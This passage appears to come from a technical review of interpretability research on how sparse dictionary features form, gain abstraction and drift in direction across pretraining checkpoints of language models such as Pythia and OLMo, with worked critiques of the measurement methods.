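*Learning to Read Out* offers more independent support because it studied readout weights instead of activations. It combined six measures of how much the readout's features change between neighbouring checkpoints and looked for a period in which all six were high. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the strongest period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600. To test for coincidence, the researchers shifted each measure in time separately and recalculated the combined score. The real alignment was stronger than chance (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). Of 21 Pythia dictionaries, 20 gave the same period, so its date is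 much more robust than the share of features in each group. In OLMo 2 7B, the strongest period ran from step 9,000 to step 28,000, but the alignment was not clearly stronger than chance (p = 0.12).

Pythia's learning rate rises during a warm-up that ends at step 1,430. Emergent features could therefore appear near step 1,000 because the updates have become large, whether or not the model has finished learning bigrams. When *Learning to Read Out* halved the warm-up of a 31-million-parameter model, the median step at which readout features peaked stayed at 64. This is some evidence against the warm-up explanation, but step 64 is long before the emergent features appear, and the experiment tracked weights in a much smaller model. Quadrupling the readout's own learning rate did move the median peak, from step 64 to step 32.

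The two phases also overlap. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last vector almost perfectly classified the subject of phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" as singular or plural. The test nouns were not in the probe's training data, and a probe given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance. The model had therefore begun to group nouns by number and carry that information to later tokens, which goes beyond bigram frequencies. In Pythia-160M's readout, the decodability of 33 of 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, rose fastest between steps 128 and 1,000. Ge and colleagues' loss comparison can't detect such changes while they have little effect on the average prediction.

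The evidence supports an early reorganisation in which the model learns frequencies before most sparse features. It doesn't establish a sharp boundary between the two phases, or that the first must finish before the second begins. Ge and colleagues compare this to information bottleneck theory, in which a network first fits its data and then compresses its representation. The comparison is loose because feature dimensionality measures overlap between directions, not how much information the activations hold about the input.

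### Gradual or abrupt emergence

A whole model could reorganise quickly even if its individual features form slowly, and the reverse is also possible. Xu and colleagues concluded that individual features usually form gradually, because most had smooth formation curves. They based these curves on the similarity of the activations for each feature's top 25 inputs.

An average can hide sudden changes, though. With 25 inputs, the measure averages similarity over 300 pairs. If inputs joined a feature's cluster one at a time, each jumping from a similarity of 0 to 1 with those already there, the average would still rise gradually, to 0.03 after 5 inputs had joined, 0.15 after 10 and 0.63 after 20.

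Ge and colleagues measured the time between a feature's first appearance and its peak norm, found that it varied widely, and concluded that features can emerge either gradually or abruptly. However, this measure can make fast emergence look slow, or suggest an abrupt change when the model changed little. A feature that reaches 95% of its peak within 1,000 steps and then rises slowly for another 50,000 counts as slow. If the crosscoder splits a concept into different features over time, those features can appear abruptly, as the repeated-text features did, while the model's ability changes little.

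Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found much larger jumps. They trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones, using the last token of each of about 26,000 exam questions. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. They suggest that the share fell because the model was either reorganising its features or training less effectively.

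The method could also explain the jumps. The SAE had only 512 features, and each question activated exactly one of them at every checkpoint. If few features were active at an early checkpoint, almost all the questions must have activated the same few. A large vector shared by all the activations could cause this even if the model already distinguished the subjects. Conversely, some features for physics and mathematics were active from the first steps, when the model can't have known any physics. The jumps therefore show when the model aligned with the final dictionary, which may be very different from when it learned the concepts.

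Checkpoint spacing limits all of these methods, because a feature that forms between two checkpoints seems to form instantly, however long it took. The gaps between the checkpoints Ge and colleagues selected grow much larger over training.

| Neighbouring checkpoints | Gap in steps | Gap in tokens | Ratio of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 0.5 billion | 2.0 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 1.0 billion | 2.0 |
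| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.0 |
| 9,000 and 14,000 | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 1.6 |
| 61,000 and 75,000 | 14,000 | 29.4 billion | 1.2 |

On a logarithmic time axis, the width of the gap between two checkpoints depends on the ratio of their step numbers, so the last gap looks less than a third as wide as the first, although it covers 55 times as many steps. A feature that took 10,000 steps to form late in training could look more abrupt than one that took 500 steps near the start.

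For the same reason, "around step 1,000" is only a rough date. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so a feature that is absent at one checkpoint and strong at the next could have formed at any step in between. The Stanford GPT-2 runs would allow much more precise dating because they have 31 checkpoints from step 500 to step 2,000, compared with three for Pythia. Ge and colleagues found that emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000 in one of those runs. A crosscoder fitted to all 31 checkpoints could distinguish features that form within 50 steps from those that take several hundred.

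## Do features for single tokens come before abstract ones?

Most of the features that dictionaries find at step 0 respond to single tokens, so some single-token features exist before any training. It's harder to tell whether simpler features also form before abstract ones during training, and if they do, why.

### Three phases and three kinds of change

Xu and colleagues call a feature token-level if it fires mainly on one specific token, and concept-level if it fires on different tokens with related meanings. One of their example concepts, user authentication, covers both "authentication" and "getRole()". They call a feature weakly concept-level if the tokens it fires on are only forms of one word, such as "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing".

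The SAE-Track study describes three phases, based on the inputs that most strongly activate each feature at successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M-deduped. During warm-up, token-level features are already present, while the other dictionary entries fire on tokens with no clear connection. In the emergent phase, illustrated with checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 11,000, entries begin to fire on groups of related tokens. In the convergent phase, both the token-level features and the features for related groups settle into stable meanings.

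They also sorted 256 randomly sampled features by how they changed:

- **Maintaining:** a token-level feature keeps its token throughout training.
- **Shifting:** a feature leaves its original token for another token or for a concept.
- **Grouping:** an entry that began as noise comes to fire on one token or one concept.

Since grouping can end in a single token, some token-level features also form during training. Shifting is harder to interpret, because the warm-started dictionary entry may now represent an unrelated feature. If the original feature instead broadened from a token to a concept, it should fire on both the old token and the new ones at some checkpoint in between.

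A feature for the word "firm" changed in a way that these categories don't capture. Xu and colleagues list six of its top inputs at each of three stages. At step 0, three of the six are about companies and three use "firm" as in "hold firm". At the middle stage, four are about companies, and one of the others is about a firm mattress. At the final checkpoint, all six are about companies.

The feature is still token-level, but it now depends on context, so it has become more abstract while covering fewer inputs. Xu and colleagues suggest that such features narrow to a token's most prominent meaning as the model learns to distinguish the meanings. Six top inputs are limited evidence, though. The feature may still fire weakly on "firm" when it describes mattresses, or another dictionary entry may now represent the adjective. Researchers could check by sorting every "firm" in a large sample by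 sense and comparing the activations.

### Measuring how far a feature has formed

Reading examples is subjective, so Xu and colleagues also built a numerical progress measure, the source of the formation curves discussed earlier. For feature i at step t, it is

Mᵢ(t) = (average similarity of the 25 activations) − (average similarity of random activations)

A feature's score is the average cosine similarity across all 300 pairs of the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint, minus the average for random inputs. If the pairs average 0.6 and random inputs average 0.1, the feature scores 0.5. Token-level features tended to score high from the start. Concept-level features started lower, rose, and levelled off. Weak features were in between.

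The starting values follow almost entirely from how often tokens repeat among the 25 inputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tokens inflate the score, and describe a weak feature whose inputs contain one ending 10 times and another 15 times. If each ending is a single token, 45 + 105 = 150 pairs, half of the total, compare a token with itself. Suppose that in an untrained network two copies of a token have a similarity of 0.8, and two different tokens have a similarity of 0.1, the same as random inputs.

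| Top 25 inputs | Pairs with the same token | Average similarity | Score at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 25 times | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Two tokens, 10 and 15 times | 150 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 25 different tokens | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

This produces the observed order at step 0 without assuming anything about what the model has learned. The measure also can't detect the change in the "firm" feature, because that feature's 25 final inputs would all contain the same token and score high at every checkpoint. Averaging only over pairs with different tokens would remove the inflation caused by shared tokens.

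The rise in the concept-level curves is more informative, since it means that the model has moved the activations of different tokens closer together. But part of the rise comes from choosing the inputs at the final checkpoint. They were chosen with the final dictionary because the final model represents them similarly, so they are likely to be more alike at the end than at most earlier checkpoints. The sample also leaves out concepts that the model represented for a while and then dropped. Choosing inputs at step 5,000 as well, and following them both forward and backward through training, would show how much the curve depends on the checkpoint at which the inputs are chosen.

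Xu and colleagues found similar curves at four deeper layers, in other Pythia sizes and in two Stanford GPT-2 models, except for a glitch in the smaller GPT-2 where the activations briefly collapsed. Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of active features instead of the vectors, showed the same trend. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to one layer or model, but they all use inputs selected in the same way.

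### Complexity scores for learned features

Ge and colleagues tested the order only among emergent features, excluding the token detectors present at step 0. They sampled 100 of these emergent features at random and gave Claude Sonnet 4 the ten text samples that activated each one most. Claude scored each feature's complexity from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed. A score of 1 meant a single word or token, 2 meant synonyms or words of one class, 3 meant phrases, categories or sentence structures, 4 meant high-level semantic structure, and 5 meant diverse contexts with a common theme.

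Features that peaked later tended to have higher complexity scores, with a correlation of 0.309 (p = 0.002). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. A linear relationship with peak time accounts for only about 9.5% of the variance in complexity. If both quantities were normally distributed and we picked two features at random, the one that peaked later would be more complex about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two quantities were unrelated. With only 100 features, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, which corresponds to between 1% and 23% of the variance.

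The true relationship may be stronger, because errors in Claude's scores would weaken the correlation. Automatic descriptions can make token detectors sound abstract, as Heap and colleagues' "trainers" feature showed. This problem seems common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation comes from its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" features got more than half of their activation from those tokens. Computing this share for Ge and colleagues' 100 features would give a complexity score that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement.

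The test also used the step when each feature's decoder norm peaked, which can be long after the feature appeared. So complex features may appear at about the same time as simple ones but take longer to reach full strength.

### Previous-token, induction and context-sensitive features

Ge and colleagues found a clearer order among three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. They selected these features by applying fixed rules to each feature's top 20 text samples.

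A previous-token feature fires on whatever follows a particular token. To count as one, a feature had to have the same preceding token in more than 80% of cases, and no single token could make up 30% or more of the tokens that activated it. Most of these features emerged between steps 1,000 and 5,000.

Induction and context-sensitive features mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An induction feature responds to repetition. If a text contains "Harriet Vane" and later "Harriet" again, the feature fires on the second "Harriet" and helps the model predict "Vane". To be classified as an induction feature, a feature had to do this in at least 20 cases without firing on the first occurrence. Context-sensitive features fire densely within particular kinds of text. They had to fire more than 4,000 times across the 20 samples, but fewer than 2 million times in 100 million tokens.

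Previous-token features fire on many different tokens, so they are not token-level in Xu and colleagues' sense. They are simpler than induction features because they need only one earlier token, while an induction feature has to relate the current token to an earlier copy of it and to what followed that copy. Ge and colleagues also found that features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the phrase between noun and verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Bayazit and colleagues saw grammar detectors replace token detectors.

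Some induction features that seem to emerge at step 50,000 in Pythia-6.9B may have replaced earlier ones, so their late dates need some caution. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoder for Pythia-160M, repeated-text features that contributed to the induction task replaced one another. The models and dictionaries differ, so the same splitting may not have happened in Pythia-6.9B, but one could check by looking for earlier features with similar activation patterns.

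### How a bilingual model's features form

In *How LLMs Learn*, the first version of their study of an English-Japanese model, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) sorted features by hand. At each of the six checkpoints, they read up to 50 of the texts that most strongly activated each of the SAE's first 100 features. A feature counted as token-level if it fired on one token, such as "cat". It counted as concept-level if it fired on words with the same meaning, such as "cat" and its Japanese translation, or on related words, such as "cat" and "dog". They classed the rest as uninterpretable.

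Uninterpretable features declined steadily over training. Token-level features increased first, then concept-level ones. Typical features at step 10,000 fired on "known" or on the Japanese word for equipment, while one at the final checkpoint fired on definitions of terms in both languages. But both kinds were present at both checkpoints. Step 10,000 already had a feature for biographical background, and the final checkpoint had one for "mile" and "miles". With 100 features per checkpoint, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, not counting disagreements over how to label a feature.

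Xu and colleagues found token-level features at step 0, while Inaba and colleagues found mostly uninterpretable features at the start. The size of the dictionary may explain the difference. Inaba and colleagues' bilingual model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, but each SAE had only 32,768 features, so many tokens had to share a feature. An untrained network doesn't place related tokens near each other, so the tokens sharing a feature would be an arbitrary mixture. Training a much larger SAE on the same early checkpoints would test this explanation.

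The published version, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, replaced the hand sorting with automatic measures and covered every layer of five models, from 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. For each feature, it computes the entropy of the tokens that activate it, H(token), which is higher when the activations are spread over more tokens. It then groups tokens with similar embeddings, computes the entropy over the groups, H(group), and defines monosemanticity as

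R = 1 − H(group) / H(token)

In the paper's example, "dog" causes 50% of a feature's activations, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%, which gives a token entropy of 0.41. "Dog" and "cat" form one group, so the group entropy is 0.14 and R is 0.66.

R alone can't distinguish token-level features from concept-level ones. A feature that fires only on "dog" has an R of 1 by definition, and so does one that fires equally on "dog" and "cat". R can also change abruptly. If 99% of a feature's activations come from "dog" and 1% from "hat", the two entropies are equal and R falls to 0.

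The language of the inputs makes up for part of this. The study calls a feature English or Japanese if more than 90% of its activations come from that language, and mixed otherwise. A mixed feature with high R usually fires on different words with similar meanings, so it is likely to be concept-level. At layer 14 of the largest model, the features went through three stages:

| Tokens seen | Approximate Pythia step | Features at layer 14 |
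|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 million | 190 | Mixed languages, low R, no clear meaning |
| 400 million to 4 billion | 190 to 1,900 | More single-language features, rising R |
| Over 4 billion | After 1,900 | More mixed features again, high R |

In the middle of training, an English feature fired on "give", "gave" and "given", and a Japanese one fired on the names of countries. The country feature already represented a concept. Features that linked the two languages came later, such as one for "assign" and its Japanese translation. Abstract features within a language therefore came before abstract features across languages, which is a more specific order than tokens before concepts.

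The pattern depended on layer and model size. Middle layers developed the most bilingual features, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Features in upper layers increasingly responded to whole phrases, such as descriptions of building materials. In the lowest layers, features often fired on unrelated tokens even late in training, which the paper attributes partly to the vocabulary being larger than the dictionary.

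To test whether bilingual features matter, the researchers took 5,000 features of one type at a time from the fully trained model and added their contribution, at a tenth of its strength, to the activations at step 10,000. Bilingual features reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.43 to 21.96 across both languages, compared with 22.17 for Japanese features and 22.28 for English ones. The later, more abstract features therefore carried information that the partly trained model could use.

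### Exam subjects in Pythia-12B

Sawmya and colleagues compared broad subjects instead of tokens and concepts, applying one SAE to exam questions at 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. A language model labelled each feature from ten questions that activated it, then used the label to predict the feature's activity on ten new questions. The researchers kept features with an F1 score above 0.9, which in practice allowed at most one false positive and no misses. They assigned a feature to a subject if the sentence embeddings of its label and the subject's name had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3.

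Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active to some extent from the first steps. Those for history, biology, chemistry and business stayed at zero until about step 10,000 and then rose steeply. By the last checkpoint, over 99% of the tracked features were active. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first group appears early because numerical, symbolic and formal language is common in the training text, and that the second group needs higher-level context, which the model learns only after simpler patterns.

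The way the paper assigns features to subjects could explain the division more simply. The five early subjects have 12 to 29 features each in the paper's full list, while the four late ones have 3 to 7. Feature 400, labelled "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", belongs to all five early subjects and none of the late ones. If that one feature fired in the first steps, it would produce the whole division. History's three features are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", so their late start is little evidence of when the model learned history. The study is therefore weak evidence for an order among subjects, and it tracked no token-level features to compare with the subject features.

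### Abstraction, frequency, layer or dependence

Across these studies, features that need more context or connect more varied tokens tend to become strong later. Abstraction itself may not cause the delay, because it is confounded with how often a pattern occurs, which layer represents it, and what else the model must compute first.

A study of factual knowledge strongly supports a role for frequency. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for linear maps from the model's vector for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", to the vector from which it predicts the matching object, "trumpet". They tested each map by editing the subject's vector and checking whether the prediction changed as intended. At eight checkpoints of two OLMo models, they also counted how often each subject and object had occurred together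 in the training batches so far.

The counts correlated with success at 0.82. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the maps worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 4,000. All these relations are of a similar kind, so large differences in abstractness can't explain their differences in timing.

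To apply this to dictionary features, we have to decide what to count. If we count how often features fire, a feature for animals should form before one for "cat" alone, because it fires more often. But to learn that "cat" and "dog" belong together, the model needs enough text where they appear in similar contexts, and this evidence may build up more slowly. Frequency is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In controlled tasks, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that models could learn a frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task was more complex.

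To separate the effects of frequency and abstraction, researchers could pair token-level and concept-level features that fire equally often and compare when they form. The order of Pythia's training data is public, so they could count occurrences up to each checkpoint, as Merullo and colleagues did. They could also use the bilingual model to vary frequency while keeping the concept the same. It was trained on 950 billion English tokens and 592 billion Japanese ones, so if frequency determines the order, English features should tend to form before Japanese features for the same concept.

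Initialisation features dominate the first two layers of Pythia-160M, so a study of those layers would find mostly token detectors at any point in training. Xu and colleagues found similar curves at deeper layers, which suggests that the choice of layer alone doesn't create the token-first order. Scoring the complexity of features in each of Ge and colleagues' single-layer crosscoders would show whether complexity still predicts when features emerge within a layer.

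The most natural explanation for when induction features emerge is that they depend on other parts of the model forming first. In the known induction circuit, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses this record to find what followed an earlier copy of the current token, so the second head can't work until the first does. Other skills may build on each other in the same way. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked simple tasks and combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either component. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3.

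However, a combined task would usually emerge after its components even if the model didn't reuse them. If a model does each of two steps correctly 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes an 80% threshold on each step before it passes on the combination. Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but all of these models learned from natural text, where simple patterns are also common.

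Only an intervention during training would test dependence directly. Researchers could train a small model while suppressing its previous-token features, for example by removing their directions from the activations at every step. In a control run, they would remove equally strong but unrelated directions. If induction features formed much later than in the control, that would show that they depend on previous-token features. Researchers could separately measure the effect of frequency on induction features by changing how often repeated sequences occur in the training text, without suppressing any features.

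## Do features keep their direction once they have formed?

A feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes, and studies of pretraining have found that directions change a great deal. It is harder to tell whether features move relative to one another or the whole representation rotates together.

### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift compares a feature's decoder direction at step t with its direction at the final step T:

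cᵢ(t) = dᵢ(t) · dᵢ(T) / (‖dᵢ(t)‖ ‖dᵢ(T)‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the feature already points in its final direction. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. A feature with a cosine of 0.3 is therefore clearly related to its final version, at more than eight standard deviations above chance, but it is still 73 degrees away from its final direction.

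The cosine between a feature's direction and its final direction always reaches 1 at the end of training, even if the direction never settles. Suppose the direction turns by 10 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints, each time a random way. The expected cosine is then 0.47 fifty checkpoints before the end and 0.86 ten checkpoints before the end. It rises steadily, even though the direction moves as fast at the end as at the start. Researchers also have to compare neighbouring checkpoints to find out whether a feature has settled.

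### Movement after the meaning has settled

In the SAE-Track study of Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues found that most directions changed substantially during training. Early on, the features' cosines with their final directions varied widely, but most were low. A feature's cosine typically stayed low at first, rose quickly, then levelled off near 1. The plateau is good evidence that the directions in the dictionaries eventually changed more slowly, because a steady random walk wouldn't produce one. The results were similar for the other Pythia sizes, deeper layers and Stanford GPT-2 models they tested.

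Xu and colleagues also plotted the paths of randomly chosen decoder vectors and marked when each feature had formed, that is, settled on its final meaning. Many features kept moving noticeably after that point. Xu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and conclude that a feature's direction can settle later than its meaning. Stecher and colleagues, who trained their dictionaries separately, report the same order for a small group of long-lived features.

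Some of this movement is expected. A token-level feature that keeps its token throughout counts as formed from step 0, when its direction depends on a random embedding, so its direction has to change as training changes the embeddings. Concept-level features that formed in the middle of training and then kept turning would be stronger evidence that features change direction after they form. Plotting the two groups separately would show how much each contributes to the movement.

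### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues compared feature directions between every pair of checkpoints in their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M. They averaged over emergent features and found a sharp turn around step 1,000, with the directions before and after it nearly at right angles. After that, the features rotated slowly, and their final directions were still notably similar to those just after the turn.

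The slow rotation is better supported than the sharp turn. Emergent features have decoder norms near zero before they appear, and a vector of length 0.03 contributes so little to the reconstruction that training barely constrains its direction. Its cosine with the feature's later direction would be near 0 even if nothing in the model had turned. The crosscoder's own training started with identical decoder vectors at every checkpoint, so something must have moved them apart, but that could have been noise in the dictionary's training.

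Initialisation features would be a better test because they are strong both before and after step 1,000. If they also turned by nearly 90 degrees, the representation itself must have changed direction. The model's weights provide some support for a real turn. *Learning to Read Out* used six measures, including the rotation of decoder directions, to date the readout's reorganisation to between steps 512 and 1,600.

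### Shared rotation and individual change

Suppose features A and B start at right angles in two dimensions, with A at 0 degrees and B at 90. Here are two ways both could turn by 40 degrees.

| | Angle of A | Angle of B | Cosine of each with its old direction | Angle between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 90° | 1 | 90° |
| Both turn the same way | 40° | 130° | 0.77 | 90° |
| They turn towards each other | 40° | 50° | 0.77 | 10° |

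The drift measure gives the same result in both cases. In the first, the features still don't interfere, and the model can behave exactly as before if the weights that read the activations turn by the same amount. In the second, the features almost coincide, so a weight vector that reads A now also reads B.

If a model's activations all rotate together during training, a sparse dictionary has to rotate with them, which makes every feature appear to drift. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains why by comparing sparse dictionaries with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The PCA loss depends only on the subspace those directions span, so rotating them within it doesn't change the loss. Rotating a sparse dictionary's directions generally destroys the sparsity of the feature strengths, so a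 dictionary that kept its old directions when the activations rotated would no longer be sparse.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis can separate the two kinds of change. Let X contain the activations for many tokens at the earlier checkpoint, one row per token, and let Y contain the activations for the same tokens at the final checkpoint. After subtracting the average from each, we look for the rotation or reflection R that minimises

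‖XR − Y‖²

R has an exact solution, which *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) applies to aerodynamic data. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. We can apply R to each earlier decoder direction and remeasure its cosine with the final one. Any remaining drift is specific to individual features.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose A and B fire independently, equally often and equally strongly. When both features turn the same way, R rotates the earlier directions by 40 degrees onto the final ones, and each cosine rises from 0.77 to 1. When they turn towards each other, the best R changes nothing, and the cosines stay at 0.77.

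In 768 dimensions, a rotation has 294,528 parameters, so researchers should fit it on plenty of text and test it on different text. They could also skip the fitting and measure the angles between pairs of features at each checkpoint, since a shared rotation leaves these angles unchanged.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much individual features drift once the checkpoints are aligned. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) comes closest, comparing layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE had an explained variance of 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on. When it was applied directly to the other checkpoint, this fell to −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. A Procrustes rotation raised it to 0.73.

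This suggests that much of the change was shared, but it is weak evidence about individual features. In a smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, SAEs could explain 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An alignment that merely matched the main directions of variation might therefore restore most of the reconstruction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a related proof that, in a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions, rotating those directions within their subspace changes the strength of each feature but leaves every reconstruction identical.

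McCann also measured how far R is from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The distance was 16.81, compared with about 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. We can turn this into an average cosine with the formula

‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 · (sum of R's diagonal entries)

With n = 512, the diagonal entries of R average 0.72, so a typical coordinate direction turned by about 44 degrees. But R is poorly determined in directions where the activations hardly vary. At the input of the bracket model, R was almost as far from the identity as a random rotation, yet the old SAE explained at least 90% of the variance there without any alignment. The bracket model has only nine meaningful tokens, so its inputs probably occupy few of the 64 dimensions, and the fit can rotate the rest arbitrarily.

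A second study found a large change that rotation could only partly undo. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued to train small models and found that probes fitted beforehand fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A general linear map plus a constant shift, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, fully restored their accuracy. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. This comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints from the same run and two pairs from different runs, but it is a good reason not to assume that drift is mostly shared rotation.

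### Other reasons for a direction to move

Stretching some activation coordinates more than others can change a feature's direction, though scaling them all equally does not. If a feature points along (1, 1) and the first coordinate triples, the feature turns 27 degrees to point along (3, 1). A Procrustes rotation can't remove this effect, because stretching changes the angles between features. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on seven tasks in sequence, over 96% of the squared change in its activations came from changes of direction rather than length. Rescaling activations to a common length, as Ge and colleagues do, would leave most of such a change in place.

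The average activation can also change feature directions. A dictionary has a constant term for the average, but if that term fits imperfectly, features that fire often may absorb some of the remainder. Suppose a feature's true direction is (0, 1) and it absorbs 0.75 of a new average that points along (1, 0). Its decoder direction becomes (0.75, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true direction. If many features absorb the same average, they all move towards it and get closer together, so this change isn't a rotation either.

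Refitting the dictionary adds noise. Even well-tuned reruns on the same checkpoint had an average similarity of about 0.80, so a cosine of 0.8 between two checkpoints might not reflect any change in the model.

A warm start reduces this noise but can make the dictionary lag behind the model. Suppose the true direction turns 40 degrees between two checkpoints and then stays still, while each round of dictionary training closes half the remaining gap. The dictionary's direction would be off by 20 degrees after the first round, then 10, then 5. The feature would seem to keep drifting after its meaning had settled, which is what Xu and colleagues observed.

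The reverse run is some evidence against a large lag. If the dictionary lagged, the turn would appear too late in the forward run and too early in the reverse run, but the alignment curves had similar shapes in both.

### A code model whose neurons keep changing

The most careful evidence that features keep changing after they are learned concerns neurons rather than dictionary features. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, over 2 trillion tokens of pretraining at a constant learning rate. Wilam followed 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len". For each element, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons in the model's MLP layers that responded most to it compared with the same word outside that role, such as in a comment.

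Wilam built two sets of prompts from the same design to measure the noise in this neuron selection. At a single checkpoint, the neurons selected with the two sets overlapped by 84%, so only turnover above 16% between checkpoints counts as change.

For the 16 elements whose grammar restricts what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y", the model's loss at those positions mostly stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the model kept relying more on the selected neurons. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats (the unit of the loss) more than removing random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training.

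The selected neurons kept changing throughout training for all 169 elements. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps late in training, about 30% of them still changed, down from 40% earlier, on top of the 16% due to noise. By the end, only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still selected, and removing the old set did no more measurable damage than removing random neurons. Yet linear probes could still identify an element from the activations with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%.

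Wilam had predicted that the neurons would settle, and checked whether the method would have detected it if they had. When Wilam added artificial settling to the data, the method detected over 99% of abrupt cases, as well as gradual ones that started by about 500 billion tokens. It couldn't detect gradual settling that started much later.

Neurons that left a set returned at a later checkpoint 57% of the time, compared with 17% for matched neurons. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can serve the same function and that training drifts among them. Random noise in the gradients could cause this drift, but the simplest version of that theory predicts slower change for common elements, and Wilam found no such pattern.

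These results apply only partly to feature directions. A shared rotation can't explain them, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each MLP neuron separately, so the neurons' coordinates can't rotate freely as the residual stream's can. But two neurons can write the same vector to the residual stream. If one replaces the other, the set of neurons changes while the feature's direction stays the same. Wilam's results therefore show that the set of neurons behind a stable behaviour can keep changing in one run of one model, but not whether dictionary features in that model drift.

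### Reusing a probe, steering vector or dictionary

A linear probe computes w · x + b, so its scores change only when the representation x changes along the weight vector w. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the direction separating safe from unsafe inputs turned by 30 to 35 degrees in four models trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs. A simple geometric model predicts that a probe from the base model should keep 87% of the separation between the two classes after a 30-degree turn, but the probes kept between 88% and 98%.

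Other tests also found that probes transfer well late in training:

- In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for the authorship of a text moved between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss, as long as they read activations at the text itself. They did worse at the position where the model forms its answer.
- *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success on benchmarks. One fitted at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B scored 0.74 on the last pretraining checkpoint, step 2,627,000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

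Dingeto's probes failed much sooner, so the number of training steps alone doesn't determine whether a probe will still work. A probe that still separates the classes may also need a new threshold, because a shift m in the average activation changes every score by w · m, where w is the probe's weight vector.

Rotation affects steering vectors more, because adding one to an activation also moves the activation along any other directions the vector now overlaps. If the feature has turned by 40 degrees, a steering vector of length 1 has a component of 0.77 along the feature's new direction and 0.64 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component may strengthen unrelated features, and lengthening the vector to make up for its weaker effect on the intended feature also increases this side effect.

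A dictionary is the hardest of the three to reuse, because thousands of encoder vectors and thresholds all have to keep working. Researchers can first try to align the new activations with the old ones, which requires text but no labels. They should compare a rotation with a general linear map, because Dingeto's probes needed the general map.

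## When does a feature begin to affect what the model predicts?

A dictionary learns whatever features help it reconstruct activations, but the model's later layers may not use some of them. To find out when a feature begins to affect predictions, researchers have to remove it at each checkpoint and see whether the predictions change, or estimate the effect of removing it.

### Deleting a feature or estimating its effect

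For tasks with one correct and one wrong next token, Bayazit and colleagues measure the effect of an ablation with the quantity

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

A feature's indirect effect is m after the deletion minus m before it, so a positive effect means the feature was helping the model choose correctly. Suppose a checkpoint continues "The senators" with "are" 6% of the time and "is" 2% of the time. Then m is log(2/6), or −1.10. If deleting a feature changes both probabilities to 4%, m rises to 0, and the feature's indirect effect is 1.10.

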